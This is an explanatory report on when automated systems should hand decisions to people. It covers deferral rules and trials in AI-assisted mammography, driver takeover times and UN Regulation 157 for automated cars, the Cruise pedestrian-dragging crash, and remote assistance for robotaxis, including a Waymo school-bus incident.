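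A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 93% of the cases to which it assigns 0.93. Many models are not calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 0.97 to cases of which it gets only 93% right. Chow's rule compares the estimated error rate of 0.03 with the deferral threshold of 0.06, so the model keeps the cases. It then makes 70 errors per 1,000 cases, while deferring them would have been as bad as 60 errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain such errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

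The model does not have to be well calibrated everywhere. In the worked example, the machine defers whenever *p* is below 0.94, so it doesn't matter whether a case at 0.99 should be at 0.96. But good calibration may not last. Jitkrittum and colleagues list several conditions in which deferral by confidence can fail. One is a change in the data between training and use, which a new scanner or an unfamiliar city could cause.

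The person's error rate is harder to estimate, because their overall record may understate how often they err on deferred cases. The machine defers the cases that are difficult for it, and these are often difficult for people too. Suppose a radiologist errs on 4% of all images but on 10% of the deferred ones. The expected loss from deferral is then 0.12, and the machine should have kept the case with *p* = 0.93. A developer who used the overall figure would have had the machine defer that case, which takes up the radiologist's time and makes the results worse.

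Deferring can also change *h*. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When set to defer a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. That class is therefore heavily overrepresented among the patients a person sees.

Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Those who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who received an even mix. People may expect variety and begin to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, as students do in a multiple-choice exam, but this explanation came from exploratory analysis. Sorting galaxies also differs from diagnosis. Still, the result undermines the usual assumption that a person's accuracy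 stays the same whatever mix of cases the machine sends.

Accuracy also varies with the time of day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent results and defers less when they worsen. It outperformed ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in these tests were simulated. In use, someone would also have to establish soon afterwards whether the expert had been right, and in cancer screening that can take years.

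### Learning to defer

A developer can estimate *p* and *h* separately and apply the formula, or train a model to make the decision directly. Researchers call the second approach learning to defer. Each training example contains a case, its correct answer, and the answer an expert gave. Let *r* be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers, let *M* be 1 if the machine's answer is wrong, and let *H* be 1 if the expert's is. Training tries to minimize the average of

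(1 − *r*) × *M* + *r* × (*H* + *c*)

A common method gives the model one score for each possible answer and an extra score for "defer". Training raises the score of the correct answer, and raises the "defer" score only on cases that the expert got right. In use, the system takes whichever option scores highest.

Unlike a simple confidence threshold, the system can learn what the expert is good at. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold does just as well if the second decider is equally reliable on every case. It does badly if the second decider is a specialist, because it sends cases outside the specialty, where the machine might have done better. It also wastes calls on cases nobody can resolve, such as an image too blurred to read.

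How often a trained system calls for a person is sensitive to the penalty its designers set for each call. In one experiment with synthetic data and a simulated human who never erred, *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that the system handed over every case when the penalty was below 0.05. That was the right solution under the experiment's assumptions, but no hospital or robotaxi company could provide enough staff to handle every case.

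Handing over the whole case can also lose information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the human and the machine have different information and each is right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better than half, but a predictor that combines the two does. This could happen if a diagnosis depended on whether two test results matched and each party had seen only one of them.

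### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) applies deferral to medical images with a system called CoDoC. Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they cannot alter, so CoDoC uses only the software's confidence score. The developers collect past cases for which they know the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these they estimate whether the software or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score, and CoDoC defers to the clinician in the range of scores where the clinician is more likely to be right. They smooth the estimates because a small set of cases contains few cancers, and the ends of the range could otherwise shift by chance.

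The main test used records of 25,856 women from two British screening centers, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The journal version, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), reports 25% fewer false positives than this procedure with the same rate of missed cancers, and 66% less work for clinicians. The reduction in false positives may be slightly smaller, since in the 2022 version specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, a reduction of about a fifth.

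Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from Dhaka. It reduced false positives for three of them but barely improved the two most accurate, even when the researchers trained it on the test cases themselves. Those two programs were much better than the radiologists, and their confidence scores did not identify the cases where a radiologist would have helped. A developer can run the same check before deployment to find out whether deferral is worthwhile.

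All of these results came from replaying old records, and Google DeepMind (2023), the company behind much of the work, called the medical settings hypothetical. The clinicians had read the deferred cases as part of an ordinary day's list. CoDoC's estimates therefore allow for those cases being harder, but they cannot show how the same clinicians would perform on a list of only deferred cases.

### The MASAI trial

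The MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, tested a more cautious design on real patients. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew the score, and for scores of 8 and above they first looked at the mammogram unmarked, then could see the software's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

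The software never decided a case alone. Its score determined whether one or two people read each woman's case, so a woman wrongly given a low score had one reader instead of two.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gave the final results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

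| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces the rate. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did.

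Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, a smaller drop than the rise in sensitivity suggests. Some of the difference could be due to chance. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, which would make finding them early worthwhile, or might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

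The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the trigger. The software marked suspicious areas for the readers as well as allocating them, and the marks may account for much of the extra detection. The trial supports the whole system, in which a radiologist looked at every image, but offers little support for leaving low-scoring mammograms unread.

### Errors that never trigger a call

A confidence trigger does not call for a person when the system is confidently wrong. In the worked example, any wrong answer with a confidence above 0.94 goes through. Calibration does not solve this, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in one of every hundred cases to which it assigns 0.99, and its confidence does not identify which one. Raising the threshold far enough to catch that case would also send the other 99 to a person.

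*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader.

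A second reader could not have caught all of these. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37. For the other 82, calling another radiologist to look at the same image would probably not have helped.

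Some researchers have recently looked for a better signal than the model's own confidence. Soen and colleagues estimate which kinds of cases the model handles well and which the expert handles well, then defer a new case to the expert if it fits the second group better. They connect this to anomaly detection, the search for inputs unlike the usual ones. Their method held up better than common alternatives when they corrupted the data in various ways. It should help when a model is confident about a kind of case it often gets wrong. But the method learns from cases with known answers, so it could still miss kinds of error that don't appear in them.

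The disagreement trigger is appealing because it uses an independent check instead of relying on the model's estimate of its own reliability. ScreenTrustCAD kept its radiologists from seeing the AI's result, which also guards against automation bias. Independence is easier to arrange between a person and a machine than between two models trained on the same images, because those models may make the same mistakes.

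A company can also have people review a random sample of the cases that triggered no call. This is the only direct way to measure silent errors, but it is slow. Assuming one in 1,000 unflagged cases is wrong, a reviewer has to check about 1,000 to find one error. MASAI did something similar by following every woman for two years, but few other systems have anything like a cancer registry where developers can find the cases the system missed.

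### The cost of too many calls

Making the trigger more sensitive is a natural response to silent errors, but when errors are rare, most of the resulting calls can be unnecessary. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and its trigger fires on 90 of those errors and on 5% of the cases it got right. The system would call for a person 5,085 times, and only 90 of those calls, fewer than one in fifty, would be useful.

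The person who answers is now looking for rare errors in a stream of correct results, much like Wolfe's searchers, who missed far more targets when targets were rare. So *h* rises with the number of needless calls, and the 90 useful calls may prevent far fewer than 90 errors. Pesenti and colleagues describe how this might happen at an airport. A baggage screener who receives one harmless pointed object after another learns to wave them through, and then waves through a knife. (Their own experiment found errors on the common type of image instead, so this remains a hypothesis in their setting.)

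In a robotaxi service, a needless call also occupies an assistant whom another vehicle may need, and can leave the car standing in traffic. The formula uses a constant *c*, but in practice *c* is higher for the tenth call in a busy minute than for the first.

Better triggers can cut the number of calls without letting more errors through. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to the standard learning-to-defer method. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the standard method at the same accuracy. This is a large improvement, but reviewing over a third of patients by hand may still be a heavy workload for a clinic.

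*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023), a paper in Cell Reports Medicine, proposes a pipeline that predicts when a radiologist will disagree with the software. The study used past data from a chest X-ray aid already in use, with which radiologists disagreed in 6.5% of cases on average. The paper calculates that the pipeline would reduce clinicians' workload by 4.8%, a small saving that nobody has yet observed in practice. It concludes that the pipeline could balance risk against workload if the predictor produced fewer false alarms.

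When a system should call for a person depends on how much time that person has to respond. A radiologist can set a doubtful image aside and return to it later, but a car at motorway speed has to alert its driver early enough for the driver to take over. The earlier the alert, the less evidence there is about whether the danger is real.

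## Taking back control of a moving vehicle

A level 3 car keeps moving while its driver gets ready to take over, covering 33 meters every second at 120 km/h. Meanwhile, the driver has to notice the takeover request, get hold of the controls and work out what the traffic is doing. Most experiments stop timing when the driver first uses the controls, which is too early to show whether the takeover was safe.

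### From the request to an understanding of the traffic

Suppose a driver is reading a phone on a motorway when the car signals the driver to take over. The times below are assumed, and real drivers' times vary a lot.

| Time after the request | What happens | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car sounds the request | 0 m |
| 1 s | The driver looks up at the road | 33 m |
| 2.5 s | The driver has put the phone down, with hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake | 83 m |
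| 3.5 s | The driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal, and the automation switches off | 117 m |
| 6 s | The car is steady in its lane, at a speed the driver has chosen | 200 m |
| 9 s | The driver has checked the mirrors and knows what the surrounding traffic is doing | 300 m |

Between 3.5 and 9 seconds, this driver is controlling a car in traffic without yet understanding the situation. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener call the handover "sufficient" at the start of this period, when the driver is physically able to steer and control speed, and "full" at the end, when the driver has complete situation awareness. Several experiments count the takeover as done when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver who grabs the wheel could pass that test without having seen a lorry alongside.

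Drivers get their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them, because reaching for the wheel is the same familiar movement in every takeover, while understanding depends on the scene. One glance shows where the other cars are, but drivers must keep watching to judge how fast those cars are approaching, and must check the mirrors one after another. Some activities also prevent drivers from looking properly until they stop doing them.

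A scheduled handover, such as one at a motorway exit, gives the driver time to prepare. But Wintersberger and colleagues point out that a driver who is notified too early may ignore the notice and decide for himself when to start.

### What 129 studies measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval from the takeover request, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular situation.

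Zhang and colleagues used three methods to find out what explains this range. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. This gives the best evidence of cause, but each comparison rests on between 4 and 17 studies. Second, they correlated conditions with takeover times across all the studies, which uses far more data but can mislead. For example, takeovers that needed a complicated response looked faster than simple ones, probably because experimenters tended to make the complicated scenarios urgent as well.

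Their third method, a linear mixed-effects model, estimates the effect of each condition while holding the others constant, and allows for some studies producing longer times overall. In the model's baseline case, a level 3 car makes an urgent request with a sound while the driver is doing a visual task without holding a device and has no other traffic to consider. The model predicts a mean time of 2.15 seconds for this case.

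| Condition | Average change within the same study | Model's prediction (baseline 2.15 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | 3.43 s when urgency is low |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | 2.71 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | 1.95 s without a visual task |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s | 2.66 s without sound |
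| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | 2.58 s |

Drivers took longer to take back control when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so: a driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking over. A slow takeover can therefore reflect care rather than an inability to respond faster.

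Drivers holding a device took longer to take back control according to all three methods of estimation, although the within-study estimate of the delay is more than twice the model's. Hands-free visual tasks delayed drivers less, and tasks that involved only listening or thinking had no clear effect. Requests that used sound or vibration worked better than purely visual ones, presumably because someone looking at a phone can miss a light on the dashboard.

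The 2.72-second average may well be too short for an owner who first has to take over after months of uneventful commuting. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through more than one condition. Participants also knew they were in an experiment.

A later review of 51 studies also found that alerts shorten takeover times and that longer time budgets lengthen them, by about 1.8% per extra second. But it linked urgent requests to takeover times about 37% longer and heavier traffic to shorter ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. The reviews may have measured different kinds of urgency, since an alert can sound urgent when the danger is not. Heavier traffic could plausibly keep drivers more alert but also give them more to check. A developer should not rely on either review's estimates without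 testing the situation in question.

Across the 129 studies, the mean takeover time and its standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82, so a condition that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. The means also leave out participants who never responded, the group a safety engineer most needs to know about.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Zhang and colleagues measured takeover time, not quality, and warn that a short time can be a sign of danger. Some of the studies they reviewed found that drivers braked or steered violently when they had little time or a heavy mental load. The review of 51 studies also found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations produce both quick responses and collisions, so this finding does not mean that responding quickly causes crashes.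 However, a developer who reports only a low average takeover time has not shown that drivers took over well.

There is much less evidence on how well drivers take back control than on how quickly they do it. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies, all of which reported takeover times. Only nine reported time to collision, the time left before impact if neither party changes speed or direction, and only eight reported how many drivers crashed.

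More recent experiments have started to fill this gap. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues put drivers in a simulator with either a moving pedestrian or a crash blocking the road ahead. The drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a task that loaded their working memory. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the secondary tasks did. They responded faster and more steadily to the crash, and their maneuvers were longer and more variable with the pedestrian. Neither secondary task required looking away or holding anything, so their smaller effect fits the 129 studies and doesn't show that distraction is harmless.

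A car might also judge the quality of a takeover as it happens. Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are weak evidence of how well a driver is taking over, just as they are of how well a driver supervises the automation. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead models a driver who misjudges distances, is especially wary of objects that approach quickly, and acts after a delay. As the real driver steers and brakes, the model updates its estimates of these limitations and predicts what the driver will do next.

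In a test with 41 people, the updating model detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not update. It could help determine when a car should keep its own emergency braking ready after the driver has taken over. But the model requires the driver's first inputs, so it cannot predict beforehand whether the car should hand over control.

### Takeovers on real roads

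Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to respond, but repeated practice makes them faster. Zhang and colleagues think simulator results may show the correct direction of an effect even if the number of seconds is wrong.

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary journeys. The cars had level 2 systems, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for planned actions, such as turning or stopping at a red light, and kept 6,206 in which the driver stayed in the same lane or continued behind the same vehicle.

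A typical simulator study measures how long the driver takes to respond to a takeover request. On the road, in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the system disengaged. These takeovers have no reaction time in the usual sense, because the driver was responding to the traffic, or to the way the car was handling it, rather than to a request. Wang and Zhou found that disengagement was more likely when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead more aggressively than their model of human braking predicted.

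The danger often peaked after the driver had control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Some of this is just physics, because a car keeps gaining on a slower one until the brakes have removed the difference in speed. The drivers may have done nothing wrong. An experiment that stops measuring when the driver takes control would miss the riskiest moment in many of these cases.

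These recordings cannot replace simulator studies of level 3 driving. Volunteers contributed some of them from their own drives, and a level 3 driver who has been reading for half an hour is unlikely to brake before the car signals a takeover.

### Working out a time budget

At 120 km/h, a car that gives its driver 10 seconds to take back control travels 333 meters in that time. Whether 10 seconds is enough depends on how many drivers need longer, which can't be determined from the average takeover time alone.

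Response times usually bunch together at the short end, with a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution has this shape. If takeover times have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the distribution's two parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln *m* − σ²/2

The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is then

1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With an assumed mean of 3 seconds and standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, σ is about 0.47 and μ about 0.99. Seven seconds is then about two standard deviations above the middle on the logarithmic scale, and about 2% of drivers take longer. The table adds two other assumed cases.

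| Mean (assumed) | Standard deviation (assumed) | Later than 7 s | Later than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.5 s | 2% | 0.3% |
| 3 s | 3 s | 8% | 3% |
| 6 s | 3 s | 29% | 9% |

The first two rows have the same mean, but in the second row about ten times as many drivers miss a 10-second deadline. Safety depends on the slowest drivers, and a mean alone doesn't show how slow they are. In the bottom row both the mean and the spread have doubled, roughly as the correlation found by Zhang and colleagues would predict for a situation that slows people down. If a developer wanted no more than one driver in 1,000 to be late, the time budget would have to be about 11.6 seconds in the top row and 23 seconds in the bottom one.

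Even these figures understate how many drivers would respond too late to avoid a collision. Many experiments count the time budget up to the moment of impact, but a driver has to start braking before then to stop in time. A car traveling at 120 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 69 meters to stop. If the request comes 7 seconds before impact with a stationary obstacle, the driver has to be braking hard within 4.9 seconds. In the top row, about 10% of drivers would not be, compared with the 2% who would miss the original deadline. If the request comes 10 seconds before impact, the driver has 7.9 seconds, and about 1% would be late. The driver may be able to steer round the obstacle later than this, but only if the next lane is free, which the driver may not have had time to check.

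Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, but a longer budget still leaves them more time to spare. Zhang and colleagues summarize an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which the mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds for 3-second budgets and 3.04 seconds for 7-second budgets. The average driver therefore had less than 2 seconds to spare with the short budget and almost 4 with the long one.

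Other early reviews concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a figure because they cannot tell from their data how often the extreme cases occur. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment in which drivers who faced no immediate danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. No practical warning time will cover everyone, and a driver who has fallen asleep or had a stroke may not respond at all.

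### When nobody responds

A car therefore needs a safe action it can take without its driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies this action for automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorway-type roads without continuous driver input. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h.

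The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. It distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. When the demand begins, the car must switch off anything the driver was watching on its built-in displays. It must also control equipment that helps the driver resume driving, such as the wipers, lights and demister. The car cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand, although handheld devices slow drivers' responses considerably.

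If the driver does not take over, the car must perform a minimum risk maneuver, normally a stop. The maneuver begins no sooner than 10 seconds after the start of the takeover demand, unless a severe failure of the system or the vehicle triggers it earlier. A car traveling at 120 km/h would cover 333 meters in those 10 seconds and, if it then slowed at 3 m/s², another 185 meters before stopping. To stop before a motorway exit, it would have to issue the demand more than half a kilometer ahead.

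This is easy for a planned event such as an exit, because the exit is on the map. It is harder for an unexpected hazard, such as a broken-down car round a bend, and the regulation sensibly requires the system to handle it. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. If a collision is imminent, it must carry out an emergency maneuver, and it may not switch itself off because the situation has become difficult. The driver can override the system at any time.

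This division of labor makes many takeover experiments less relevant to such cars. Zhang and colleagues describe a predictive model based on six experiments, and in all six the driver had to deal with two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. A car that meets the regulation should deal with them itself and call the driver for problems that develop more slowly. The experiments still matter for level 2 cars and for estimating how a driver will cope if an approved system fails to do what the regulation requires.

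Stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk maneuver. The car may change lanes only if that reduces the overall risk, and it normally waits at least 3 seconds after the maneuver begins before doing so. It signals the lane change with its indicator instead of its hazard lights, then turns the hazard lights back on.

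The rules also let the car change lanes more aggressively during a minimum risk maneuver. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s². In a minimum risk maneuver, the limit is 3.7 m/s², and if the car is moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane, it may leave half the usual time gap. These looser limits put the vehicle behind at slightly greater risk so that the car can stop out of the way. If the car cannot reach a shoulder, it may still stop in its own lane.

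### Handing control back to the car

A driver who has taken over because of roadworks or rain will often want to return control to the car afterwards. Wintersberger and colleagues divide this process into three stages: initialization, when the driver or the car switches the function on; the handback itself, when the driver gives up control; and re-engagement, when the driver returns to other activities. They note that few researchers have studied it, perhaps because the car, unlike a driver, does not have to stop another activity before taking control.

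If a driver presses the button to turn on automated driving and looks away without noticing that the system has not started, nobody is in control. This would be mode confusion, a false belief about what the automation is doing or who is driving. UN Regulation 157 forbids activation when the system can no longer meet the requirements. That protects against an unfit system taking over, but makes it more important that the driver notices when the system does not start.

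Repeated handbacks could also be a problem. On a road with patchy lane markings, a car might accept control, lose the markings and request a takeover a minute later. By then the driver may have picked up the phone again and would have to repeat the sequence in the first table. The car could avoid some of this by offering to drive only when a long stretch of suitable road is likely ahead, but the driver would then do more of the driving.

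Most handbacks are the driver's choice, but the car could also take control itself, for example if the driver has a seizure or is about to crash. Wintersberger and colleagues expect drivers to resent this, and it raises the question of what justifies letting a car overrule the person in it. The car may also be wrong about the emergency. Wintersberger and colleagues also suggest that control could pass gradually in either direction, since an abrupt switch mid-bend may destabilize the car. Sharing the steering this way creates its own interface problems.

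### When stopping does harm

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take control, so its main fallback is to pull over and stop. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi severely injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while pulling over.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, which she had entered against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the car stopped, wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision, and then began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her about 20 feet.

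The engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise also hired, traced the decision to three errors. As reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and incorrectly determined its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and remained stopped. Clearing the lane after a minor side impact is reasonable, and a human driver might do the same, but the software had mistaken this collision for one.

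A human driver who had just hit someone would know that the person must be somewhere, and would get out and look. The Cruise car could not make that inference or check, so if it did not detect the woman, it would not treat the space beneath it as occupied. A minimal risk maneuver begins after something has gone wrong, and a collision can leave a car with worse information about its surroundings than it had before.

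Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona, who received the first report of any accident, may have seen what was happening. According to notes a Cruise employee took when interviewing them the following week, one operator saw and heard the bumps, and another saw the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview either operator, so this is weak evidence. If the notes are right, the car began to move without waiting for anyone to confirm that it was safe.

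Cruise's staff also assumed at first that the event had ended when the car stopped. The first video they had was 14 seconds long and did not show the dragging. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. An engineer reported the second movement in the company's incident channel at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision.

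A simple remedy is for a car to stay still after any contact with a person until someone has confirmed that it can move. UN Regulation 157 has a similar rule for the motorway systems it covers. After a collision that a competent and careful driver would notice, the car must respond as national traffic law requires, for example by stopping, and must call its driver. But such a rule works only if the car detects that it has hit a person, and the Cruise car had misclassified its collision. To guard against that error, a car would have to stay still after any impact it could not identify.

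A car that stops and stays put after an impact will sometimes block a lane needlessly, perhaps in front of an ambulance, because some impacts are harmless. At a city junction, where traffic is slow and people are on foot, staying put is usually still the better choice. In the fast lane of a motorway, however, the next vehicle may arrive at 120 km/h and cause a worse collision than the first.

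## Helping or driving a machine from a distance

A robotaxi that has stopped and cannot continue has nobody on board to help it. Its company can send a worker to the car, which takes time, or have someone in an office help over a data link. How much good or harm the remote worker can do depends on what the link lets them send.

### Three kinds of remote work

A remote monitor receives data from the vehicle and sends nothing until something looks wrong. A remote assistant sends an answer or a path to follow, and a remote driver sends steering, braking and acceleration commands.

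One way to tell remote assistance from remote driving is to ask whether the car or the person has to respond if a child steps in front of the car. A car that is only being assisted has to detect the child and brake on its own, whereas a remote driver has to do this while looking at a screen.

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. Their replies describe this work in unusual detail, but the companies were writing to a critic and had good reason to understate the human role. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes one of the more cautious arrangements. Aurora's specialists can send its driverless trucks only suggestions. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

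At May Mobility and Motional, the vehicle can propose a plan, and a remote worker approves it or suggests another. Zoox's staff monitor its robotaxis as well as answering their requests. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive its vehicles remotely. Job titles don't reliably show what remote staff do. Motional, for example, told Markey that it does not use remote assistance operators, then described agents in Las Vegas who approve or change its cars' plans.

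Some commands are hard to classify as either helping or driving. Tesla's staff can "nudge" a car a short distance forward or back. If a Waymo car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a trained agent could use a tool to prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training and that it has no remote drivers. Whether the tool counts as remote driving depends on whether the car would still brake for a child while creeping forward, which Waymo did not specify in its letter to Markey.

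### From the car's question to its next movement

Waymo has published the most about how a single request works. *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a building site where cones stand in an unusual pattern, so the car cannot determine which lane they close. The car sends a request for a person to confirm the lane. While it waits, it keeps control and continues working on the problem with its own sensors. According to the company's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

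If the car is still waiting, software assigns the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps because whatever explains the scene may have happened before the request arrived.

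The agent then answers the question. For a harder problem, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane, or can draw a path for it to consider. Waymo says requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time and the connection delay.

Traffic can change in a few seconds, so the car has to check the agent's answer against what its sensors now detect. Waymo's letter cites a video in which an agent suggested a path and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it merge back into the road, and the car did so. The agent returns to the pool after each request, and the next request may come from a different car.

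Sometimes a remote operator's answers are not enough to get the car out of the way, and someone on site has to move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to do this at the scene of a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. A delay that would be short for an ordinary stranded car is long when police are responding to a shooting.

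### The Austin school bus

On January 12, 2026, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, that a school bus had no active signals, and the robotaxi passed the bus while it was picking up children. This account, from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary.

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms on the driver's side. The empty robotaxi, coming the other way, stopped for the bus as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so.

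Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the eastbound lane beside the robotaxi. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

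The car had done the right thing without help, and a person's answer then led it to do the wrong thing. The evidence doesn't support much more than that. The NTSB has not explained what the agent could see, how long they took to answer, or why they answered "No", and it has not named a probable cause. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further in its headline than the investigators did. The agent's answer was wrong, but a probable cause would also have to cover the software that acted on it.

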